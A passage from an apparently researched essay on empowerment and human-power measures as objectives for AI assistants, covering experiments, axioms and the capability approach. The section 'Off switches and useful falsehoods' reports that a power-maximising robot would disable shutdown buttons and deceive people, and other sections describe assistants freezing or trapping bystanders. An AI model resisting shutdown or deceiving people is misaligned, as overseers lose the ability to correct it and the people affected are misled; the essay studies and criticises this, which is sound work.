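An assistant can instead guess the person's goal, and *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a small grid world. The assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a simulated person. When it chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, it succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from its list, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.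 An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps. So guessing is better when the assistant has a short, accurate list of goals, and empowerment is safer otherwise.

### Estimating empowerment

In the grid world, Du and colleagues could count the different end states. A simulated moon lander moves continuously, so they instead tried ten random sequences of controls from each position and measured the variance of where the lander ended up. Twenty people then flew it with a copilot that could override their controls but wasn't given the landing site. Adding a small bonus for variance to the copilot's reward for landing raised the success rate from 17% to 33%.

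Variance is a crude substitute for empowerment, because wind could also make the lander's final position vary without giving the pilot more control. The method therefore assumes that such noise is small and about the same everywhere.

Franzmeyer and colleagues instead counted the states that another agent could reach within a set number of steps. A plain count gives a state the agent almost never visits the same weight as one it visits daily, so they also used entropy, which accounts for how likely each state is. If each action has only one possible result, this entropy equals the information that the agent's behaviour carries about its future state, as in effective empowerment. Their simplest version looked only one step ahead and measured how unpredictable the agent's next move was. This is easy to compute, but I doubt it would transfer well to people, since someone who is lost can be unpredictable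 too.

Their helpers learned to hold a door open for another agent and to protect it from pursuers in a game of tag. In tag, they did better than helpers that received the protected agent's own reward, probably because a measure of choice gives feedback at every moment, while the penalty for being caught is rare. But when an apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, a helper that planned only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have fewer choices in the corridor than in the open.

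Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in more complicated environments. They trained neural networks to recognise which future states tend to follow a given situation. One prediction takes account of the person's current action and another leaves it out, so the difference estimates how much the action matters:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

The average of this quantity is the mutual information in their definition. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person earned 91 points with their assistant, compared with 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. Their assistant learned to follow the person's lead. After the person put an onion in an empty pot, the assistant added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

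They also proved that, over a long enough period, a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. This is the best theoretical reason to think that empowering people helps them get what they want. However, the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, whereas real people care a lot about whether a room is clean and not at all about where each particle of dust ends up.

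### A coding assistant

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, contains the most practical test so far. It studies assistants that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. These often start well but write too much, guessing at decisions the programmer hasn't made yet. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop at a real choice.

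The training method has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the code after the cut is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.50. The first three together have a probability of about 0.82, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.41. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the next one to the programmer.

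Predictability is connected to empowerment by an inequality. The information that a programmer's next token carries about the finished program can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well type it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. For example, a variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

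The method therefore optimised predictability. The assistant never estimated how many different programs someone could go on to write. The lay summary of the conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as text the assistant "is confident every human would write". In the experiments, another language model, Gemma, wrote the example solutions to all 4,138 training problems.

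Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 problems, with Gemma in the role of the human programmer. Gemma solved more than twice as many problems with one of the assistants they trained as with the best alternative. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

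| | New training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference of 14 out of 18 people (78%) has a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The acceptance rate was 31% higher with the new training, but the assistant with that training made far fewer suggestions, so each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Participants rated the newly trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance.

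These results make a good case for assistants that stop when they are unsure. They are weaker evidence for empowerment, since the participants may have liked the shorter and less frequent interruptions. The study didn't compare the new training with training on short suggestions of a fixed length, though the simulations did. The main evidence for this alternative to preference satisfaction is also itself a measure of people's preferences, which is a little awkward.

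### People who want fewer options

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Zhao objects that people don't always want to be as empowered as possible. Tourists board a submarine that they can't leave for hours, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to a tree. A protester who could walk to any of 16 places in the next hour has 4 bits of empowerment, and 0 once she is tied up. An assistant that maximised this number would refuse to tie her up, and might cut the rope. Myers and colleagues raise a similar worry about a family deciding whether to have a child. Parents have fewer options for their holidays, but people wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason.

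The difficulty also arises with ordinary choices, because using one option often means giving up others. Suppose Ben can spend his savings on any one of seven things or keep them. He has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment, until he buys something. An assistant whose objective is his total empowerment over the coming year does best if he never spends the money. Du and colleagues saw the same problem in the moon lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the lander hovering, because a lander on the ground can't go anywhere.

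Defenders can reply that these assistants consider the wrong period. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper stopped blocking the corridor once it planned further ahead, and a protester who goes home tomorrow loses almost no empowerment over a year. Some commitments, such as a binding promise to repay a loan, even increase empowerment in the long run. But Zhao doubts that anyone can choose the right period, because too short a period makes the assistant short-sighted and too long a period makes it hoard. No choice of period helps with permanent commitments that people value in themselves, like having a child.

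Another reply uses effective empowerment. If the protester would have stayed by the tree anyway, her behaviour is equally predictable with and without the rope, so the assistant has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to help her.

A designer could also combine empowerment with some knowledge of the person's goal, as Du and colleagues did when they rewarded the copilot mainly for landing. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that an assistant needs only to empower people. Zhao considers an assistant that switches from empowering someone to helping with their goal once it detects that they have committed to one, and expects this to bring back many of the usual alignment problems.

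### Too many options

Empowerment counts options even when they are worthless to everyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface offers seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one or do nothing, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. Another interface lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps. Including the case where nothing happens, this gives only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the useless switches, and adding more switches makes its preference stronger.

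The formula also ignores the effort of choosing. A menu with 1,024 dishes gives a diner 10 bits of empowerment and a menu with eight gives 3, even if most diners would give up on the longer one. People do seem to dislike having too little control over a task, but that is different from wanting a longer list to read. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

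Effective empowerment correctly assigns 0 bits to the switches, because someone who pursues one of the four goals never touches them. It assigns 2 bits to the working interface if the goals are equally likely. But it would also assign 2 bits to an interface that always delivered the wrong goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that swapping the outcomes leaves the information unchanged, because an observer can still work out what the person was trying to do. They conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals offers any guarantee here.

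### Manipulation and false beliefs

Empowerment passes the test that most of the earlier measures failed. If the scheduler refuses double bookings and the machine is free, Ben can take the morning, the afternoon, both or neither, so he has 2 bits. If Ana's assistant has booked the whole day, he has 0 bits, and persuading him to be happy about it doesn't raise the number. (An assistant that cared only about Ben's empowerment would rather Ana never booked anything, so a measure for one person can't settle how they should share.)

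But Ana's assistant can also stop Ben from using the machine by deceiving him about what he can do. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's empowerment from the observations it anticipates, and so from its own model of the world. I'll call this believed empowerment. The table compares it with the other two versions in the two-room example, where Ben has a key and at first goes next door half the time.

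| What happens | Maximum | Effective | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben finds that he prefers his own room and stays there | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Messages make him feel guilty about leaving, so he stays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone convinces him that his key doesn't work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone secretly changes the lock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lie about the key does not change the maximum, because Ben could still open the door if he tried. The lie lowers effective empowerment, but so would a good reason to stay. It also lowers believed empowerment, which the new lock leaves unchanged. Believed empowerment would rise if someone gave Ben a button that did nothing and told him it opened a third room.

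Effective empowerment also gives an assistant a reason to change Ben's behaviour. If he goes next door one time in ten, persuading him to go half the time raises his score from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, whether or not he has any reason to go there. A designer who wants a measure that persuasion can't affect therefore has to use the maximum, despite the useless switches, and check separately that people know what they can do.

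Because the maximum ignores people's decisions, it protects Ben after Ana's assistant has worn him down into giving up the machine, but it also obstructs the protester. If a clear decision could override the measure, Ana's assistant would only need to persuade Ben to announce one. Letting Ben take his slot back at any time would deal with his case, but it wouldn't help the protester, who wants the rope because she can't easily undo it.

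## Power shared among several people

Ben's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1 when Ana takes the machine for the morning. An assistant that maximises only his empowerment therefore has a reason to keep her off the machine, and an assistant that maximises only Ana's has the same reason to keep Ben off it.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) finds a similar conflict in a simulation of two linked pendulums, where empowerment measures how much each can influence its own angle. Both can have high empowerment at once, but each then generally has less than a pendulum that dominates the other. When the stronger pendulum maximised its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the weaker one could reach high-empowerment states that it otherwise could not.

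### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

Most research on empowering assistants involves one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later moments counting slightly less, when the assistant behaves according to $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

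$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi) > 0$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the behaviour of a reference assistant in the same surroundings. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

A list of places the bystander could end up would miss some losses of this kind. If a porter wheels a patient wherever the porter likes, the patient could still end up in any room in the hospital, but the patient's own actions no longer determine which one.

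Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander by at least $\delta$, and chooses them more often than the reference assistant by a total of $\eta$. The bystander loses overall if $\eta\delta$ exceeds everything they gain in other ways. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, so the experiments have to show whether assistants learn to choose such actions.

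The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and score a point for reaching it, and the goal then reappears elsewhere. Walls and boxes block their way. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

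| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two objectives could be due to chance in the top two rows, but not in the bottom two. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that an empowerment-maximising assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

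In the bottom row, the assistant can hold the bystander still for three steps at any time. In a layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. They think an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for the interference and has less reason to stop it. If this is right, the 27% rate is low because of that assumption, and the assistant still gives the bystander no weight.

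Assistants with less drastic abilities also caused harm. One that couldn't pull boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The third case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the third assistant left the bystander no worse off.

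The percentages measure how often the bystander lost some empowerment, not how much they lost. The program that generated the layouts was also designed to start the user in a spot where boxes could trap them. The results therefore show that helpful assistants can disempower bystanders unintentionally, but not how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

### Adding people's empowerment together

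One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before they could score. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander scored more points, but the user scored fewer.

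Yang and colleagues note that nothing in the method justifies giving both people equal weight. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

The sum also ignores how power is divided, as the shared machine shows. If Ana and Ben split the day, each can use one slot or leave it, so each has 1 bit and the total is 2. If Ana has both slots, she has 2 bits and Ben has 0, and the total is still 2. Maximising the total therefore does not favour leaving Ben a slot. Raising Ana from 512 options to 1,024 also adds 1 bit to the sum, the same as raising Ben from one option to two. Most people would think Ben's first real choice matters more.

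### From options to attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that gives such first choices extra weight. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived most of this measure from axioms, which are formal conditions that a good measure should meet. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to increase people's power without guessing what anyone wants. Power here means the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever a person's actual goals are.

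They start with one person and one possible goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ben's job has run. Its attainability for person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils the goal} \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without it} \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. If Ben would succeed with probability 0.8 after exactly three steps, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, the attainability is $0.99^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.78$. The robot needs a model of what Ben would do if he had this goal, but it doesn't estimate whether he has it.

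The axioms at this stage don't quite determine the formula. They require attainability to depend only on how probable different courses of events are, and to follow from its values one step later. This allows the robot to transform those values before and after averaging them. Heitzig and Potham make what they call a pragmatic choice and use the simplest option, a plain average with a discount.

A person's individual power combines the attainability of all their possible goals:

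$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here the axioms determine everything except the number $\zeta$:

1. Power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on what they are. It rises with the attainability of any goal, and a new goal that the person can't reach leaves it unchanged. A comparison of two situations also ignores any goal that is equally attainable in both. Together these conditions require a sum with one term per goal.
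2. Shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The terms must therefore grow faster than attainability itself.
3. Delaying every goal by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. This leaves only $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ above 1.
4. When two situations have nothing to do with each other, a person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each. This requires the logarithm.

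If Ben can bring about either of two outcomes for certain, he has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. If he can instead choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two outcomes, he can reach any one of four outcomes with probability one half. With $\zeta = 2$ the sum is $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, so he has 0 bits. With $\zeta = 1$ he would have 1 bit, as much as someone with two certain options. A higher $\zeta$ thus favors reliable options. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural value, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, but the axioms don't require it.

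This measure handles the cases of Ben and the two rooms well. If he comes to prefer his own room, he keeps his 1 bit, because he could still go next door if he wanted to. If someone falsely convinces him that his key doesn't work, his power falls to 0, because he wouldn't try the door even if he wanted to go. It also falls to 0 if someone secretly changes the lock. None of the three versions of empowerment gets all of these cases right. But the robot's model of Ben has to include his beliefs, or its calculation will miss the drop in power caused by the lie.

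### Giving the first bit more weight

The next step combines everyone's individual power at a given moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Some of the axioms apply the conditions on goals to people instead. Swapping two people's levels of power makes no difference, and more power for anyone is better. A more unusual axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the aggregate unchanged. Heitzig and Potham include it because they worry mainly about people who lack power. It prevents a few very powerful people from making up for everyone else's lack of power.

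Together with the condition about delay, these axioms leave three possible shapes for each person's contribution. Either of two further axioms selects the exponential shape used in the formula. Under the first, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. Under the second, some losses are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can outweigh them. The designer has to choose the number $\xi$, which sets the degree of inequality aversion.

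Suppose Ana's and Ben's possible goals are the four ways each could use the machine: morning, afternoon, both or neither. Ignoring the small discount for delay, an inequality parameter of 1 gives these results:

| Who may use the machine | Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, all day | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.32 |
| Ben, all day | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.32 |
| Each has one slot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
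| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The split scores $-\log_2(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 0$ and Ana's monopoly scores $-\log_2(\tfrac14 + 1) \approx -0.32$, so the scheduler chooses the split. Locking everyone out is perfectly equal but scores lowest, because the aggregate rises whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any.

If Ana's assistant persuades Ben to want her to have the machine, none of these numbers change, because the afternoon is still one of his possible goals and the measure depends only on whether he could have it if he wanted it.

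Sharing doesn't always score best on this measure. If every job needs the machine for the whole day, a single slot is useless. The split then gives each person 0 bits, and the aggregate is −1. Letting one person use the machine all day gives that person 1 bit and raises the aggregate to about −0.58.

### How strongly to protect one person

With $\xi = 1$, Ana's monopoly could never beat the original split, however much power she gained from it. Even if her power were infinite, the aggregate would be $-\log_2(0 + 1) = 0$, which only equals the split. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. If everyone involved has 1 bit, taking away one person's only bit can't be made up by any gains to $k$ others, as long as

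$$k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$$

With $\xi = 1$ this protects Ben against one other person, and with $\xi = 2$ against three, but it doesn't protect him against a crowd. Suppose $\xi = 1$ and he lives with a million other people who have 1 bit each. The robot would take his last bit if this gave each of the others about 1.5 millionths of a bit. A large enough prejudiced majority in Williams's example could outweigh a minority in the same way.

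To protect Ben against any gain to a million people, the designer needs a $\xi$ of about 20. The measure then behaves much like the worst-off rule, and the robot will pass up large gains for almost everyone to avoid a small loss to the person with least power. Heitzig and Potham accept that their demands about inequality may look extreme, but argue that everyone has some minimal individual rights, which a designer can't trade against benefits to others. Under this measure, though, the protection depends on the size of the population, which is strange for a right, so a designer who believes in such rights may do better to state them as separate constraints.

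### Power over time and under uncertainty

A robot also has to compare a loss of power today with a loss next year, and a certain loss with a possible one. The complete objective is

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \geq t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

where $\gamma_r$ sets how much later power counts, $\eta$ penalises an uneven distribution over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. The axioms for each of these two steps allow three kinds of formula: one that is neutral about unevenness or risk, one that favours it and one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalty in both cases.

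| Step | What the axioms settle | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | An average over next states, possibly transformed | The plain average, the discount $\gamma_h$ and the list of goals |
| One person | The logarithm of a sum of powers | How much to prefer reliable options ($\zeta > 1$) |
| Everyone now | The exponential form | How much to avoid inequality ($\xi > 0$) |
| Over time | One of three forms | The form, $\gamma_r$ and $\eta$ |
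| Under uncertainty | One of three forms | The form and $\rho$ |

The axioms are value judgements too. Someone who thinks that an all-powerful person should count will reject the aggregate before choosing any parameter.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose people's possible goals concern only the current day. The aggregate is then −0.32 every day, whether Ana and Ben take turns having the machine for full days or Ana has it permanently. The formula combines people within each day and ignores which of them has the machine, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer taking turns to shutting Ben out permanently.

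In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, which combines each person's days first and then combines people. With $\xi = 2$, the other two parameters at 1 and no discounting, two days of taking turns score −1.64 and two days of Ana's monopoly score −2.09. Heitzig and Potham prefer the original order mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to track the balance of power at any moment, but the opposite order seems better for a shared machine.

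The robot takes actions with higher expected scores more often, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. The designer sets how strongly it favours higher scores. Heitzig and Potham recommend this approach because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might sacrifice them.

### Menus, confirmation and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in several simple situations. One is the choice of how many options to offer. A diner who makes mistakes will often fail to pick the dish she wants from a menu of 1,024. If her choices follow the Boltzmann model with reliability $\beta_h$, the best number of options is

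$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers 19 dishes, which gives her about 2.4 bits of power. The menu of 1,024 dishes would give her less than 0 bits.

Nineteen dishes may still be too many, because the same model implies that she would pick the one she wanted only 53% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the success rate is always at least 50%, but it gets close to 50% for more careful diners because the robot responds to their greater skill by lengthening the menu. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 halves the menu and raises her success rate to about 70%, so the choice of $\zeta$ substantially affects how often people get what they want.

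The robot also checks orders that it can't undo. Suppose Ben wants it to do either A or B, but gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. If the robot acts at once, he gets what he wants with probability 0.9. If it asks him to confirm, he has to make the same mistake twice to get the wrong result, but confirmation takes time and he may fail to confirm a correct order. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attainability of his goal is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 if the robot asks back once and 0.958 if it asks back twice. So it asks once, and Ben gives his order twice in total. (Heitzig and Potham had said in 2025 that the robot would ask back twice.)

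This calculation assumes a robot that cares only about Ben's current power. In 2025 they expected a more far-sighted robot to ask more often, because Ben keeps the power to decide until the robot acts. They argue that the robot will eventually obey, since otherwise Ben couldn't attain the goal at all. The protester who wants someone to tie her to a tree might still have to wait if the robot is far-sighted, but she is better off than with an assistant that simply maximises her empowerment, because being tied up is one of her possible goals.

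Commitments are another way to increase people's power. If the scheduler promises to hold Ben's slot until noon, he can plan his morning around it. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, a fully maximising robot can't do better than to commit at the start to whatever it would have done anyway. Usually this is strictly better than making no promise, because the person no longer has to guess. A real person couldn't take in a complete description of a complicated plan, so in practice the robot would have to decide which promises are worth making. It could, for example, offer a few labelled buttons, each of which commits it to a policy that suits a different group of goals.

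They also expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people plan assuming that others will follow those norms. They make this prediction informally and don't prove it.

### Off switches and useful falsehoods

The same objective gives the robot a reason to protect itself. Suppose a person has more power with the robot's help than without it, and the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button adds to the person's power because they might want to pause or destroy the robot. But a person who presses it loses the robot's help, temporarily or permanently. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the robot will disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. It will also disable the pause button if it expects people to press that button often, or if they rely heavily on the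 robot.

In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working as long as the chance of a press at each step is below about one in eleven. This looks too optimistic. Their proof values $y$ bits of power at $-y^{-\xi\eta}$, whereas their formula for the aggregate implies $-2^{-\xi\eta y}$ for a single person. If $\xi$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the corrected condition is

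$$\gamma_r\, p\,\big(2^{10} - 1\big) < 1$$

where $p$ is the chance of a press. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the robot leaves the button working only if $p$ is below about one in a thousand. A loss of ten bits means that the person can attain about a thousand times fewer goals, so the formula treats even a short pause as very serious.

The robot may also have a reason to deceive people about one another. For example, the users of a lake might overfish it if they knew that nobody checks the catches. A robot could tell each of them that the neighbours check carefully. The lie would protect the fish and leave everyone able to attain more of their goals, so the measure can reward it, even though it penalises a lie that stops Ben from using his key. Heitzig and Potham predict this kind of manipulation where correct beliefs would lead people to an outcome that is bad for all of them, and they suggest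 adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

They say it isn't clear that resisting destruction or spreading false beliefs is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they raise aggregate human power. That defence assumes that the robot measures power correctly. Someone who reaches for the destroy button probably doubts that it does, and a robot with a faulty model would disable the button as confidently as one with a good model.

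Two of their proposals would reduce the risk. The designer can make the robot assume it might break down or become corrupt, which gives it a reason not to let people depend on it too much. The designer can also use the measure as a limit on the robot's actions, so that it serves its principal in the ordinary way as long as people's aggregate power doesn't decline in the long run. This limit wouldn't give the robot the same reason to seek ever more influence in order to help people, but the robot would still need to estimate everyone's power.

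### Models and lists of goals

All of these calculations rely on a model of the world and a model of how people would pursue each possible goal. Errors in either can leave people much worse off. If the robot's model sets the diner's reliability $\beta_h$ at 3 when it is really 2, the robot still offers 19 dishes, but she gets the one she wants 29% of the time instead of the 53% the model predicts. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models that overestimate how much power people have.

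The list of possible goals matters just as much. Padding Ben's list changes the measure, even though persuading him doesn't. Suppose someone adds three goals that come true whatever anyone does, such as that the sun rises tomorrow. When Ana has the machine all day, Ben attains four goals instead of one, so he appears to have 2 bits of power. The aggregate for her monopoly rises from −0.32 to 1, while the aggregate for the split rises only from 0 to 0.51. The scheduler would therefore give Ana both slots.

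The 2025 version suggested using goals that exclude each other, which would prevent this. The 2026 version requires only that every state of the world fulfil at least one goal. Heitzig and Potham recognise that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result, and they consider making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to write a list. But then an interface with useless switches would again seem to give people a great deal of power, since every combination of switch positions would be a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, say that a robot maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of goals, and they leave the remedy to another paper. They don't claim the measure is a safe objective on its own.

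Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way to monitor a system already in use. An auditor records how often people attain their goals and compares this with how often they would do so by chance. If there are four equally likely goals and people succeed 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, then outcomes carry at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about people's goals. The auditor should check that success is above chance, because a system that reliably thwarted people would also score above zero. The auditor needs to know people's actual goals, which the robot's own calculation does not require. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would use this method only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

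Heitzig and Potham's measure has had very little testing. In 2025 they trained a robot in a small simulated grid with one person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce useful help, but an experiment with only one person couldn't test how the robot would divide power. The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations, each with one person making one choice. Empowerment and a quantity that rises with individual power often ranked the situations differently, with a rank correlation of 0.58. No published experiment has tested the measure on a group of real people.

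Even with perfect models, the measure treats all possible goals as equally important. If Ben can choose between eight colours of wallpaper but can't see a doctor, he has 3 bits of power. If he can decide whether to see a doctor but has no say over the wallpaper, he has 1 bit. To rank the second situation higher, a designer would have to decide which goals matter most, the judgement Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid.

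## Capabilities and lists of basic goods

The capability approach starts from a judgement about which goals matter most. Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) introduced it as an alternative to utility and to counting money and other resources. It later inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure of power.

### Resources, functionings and capabilities

Resources are what a person has, such as money, goods and legal rights. Functionings are what the person does and is, such as reading, working or being well nourished. Capabilities are the functionings that the person could achieve by choosing to. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both lack the functioning of being well nourished, but only the one who is fasting has the capability.

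Whether people can turn a resource into a functioning depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls conversion factors. A booking on the shared machine is a resource. Ben can turn it into finished work only if he knows how to run the software, his employer lets him use the machine, and his internet connection works.

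In Sen's best-known case, two people have equal means, but one has a disability and gets less utility from any given income. Suppose they have 100 units of money to divide, and $y$ units bring the disabled person $\sqrt{y}$ of utility and the other person $2\sqrt{y}$. The sum of utilities is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other gets 80, so the one with greater needs also gets less money. Giving each person 50 ignores the cost of a wheelchair. The worst-off rule would give the disabled person 80, but only because he gets so little utility from money. If he has a cheerful temperament and gets as much utility from money as the other person does, all the standard rules divide it equally, and he still can't climb the stairs to the library. Sen concluded that a fair comparison should look at what each person can do.

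### Which capabilities count

Sen has never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter and would leave each society to choose and weigh them through public debate. Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum argued that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each. A designer can start measuring with Nussbaum's list, but Sen's approach first requires a debate that the users of a shared AI system have probably never held.

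Lists of basic needs are usually shorter than lists of capabilities and cover what people must have to avoid serious harm, such as food, water, shelter and health care. It is easier to check whether these needs are met, because an inspector can see whether food arrived. But a well-run prison could meet most of them while giving inmates very little control over their environment.

Adding trivial options doesn't count as an improvement on any of these lists. Increasing Ben's choice of wallpaper colours from eight to 1,024 raises his power from 3 bits to 10 on Heitzig and Potham's measure, but it doesn't improve his access to a doctor.

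### When an AI system benefits someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas into a formal model of what it means for an AI system to benefit a person. The person has resources $x$ and characteristics $c$, and lives in social conditions $s$. A pattern of use $f$ turns these into a life:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

Here $b$ lists everything the person does and is. The set of all the lives she could choose is her freedom, $Q$. Her real freedom, $Q^*$, contains only the lives that reach a minimum on every basic capability:

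$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \geq \theta \,\}$$

The function $r$ rates a life on each capability on a list of basic ones, such as Nussbaum's ten, and $\theta$ gives the minimum for each. The minimums can be lower for someone with a profound disability who could never reach the usual level.

She also has goals of her own, such as a career and a family. The model rates each life separately on each goal and never combines the ratings into one number. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Her best available lives are those that no other available life beats. This is the Pareto test applied to one person's goals instead of to several people.

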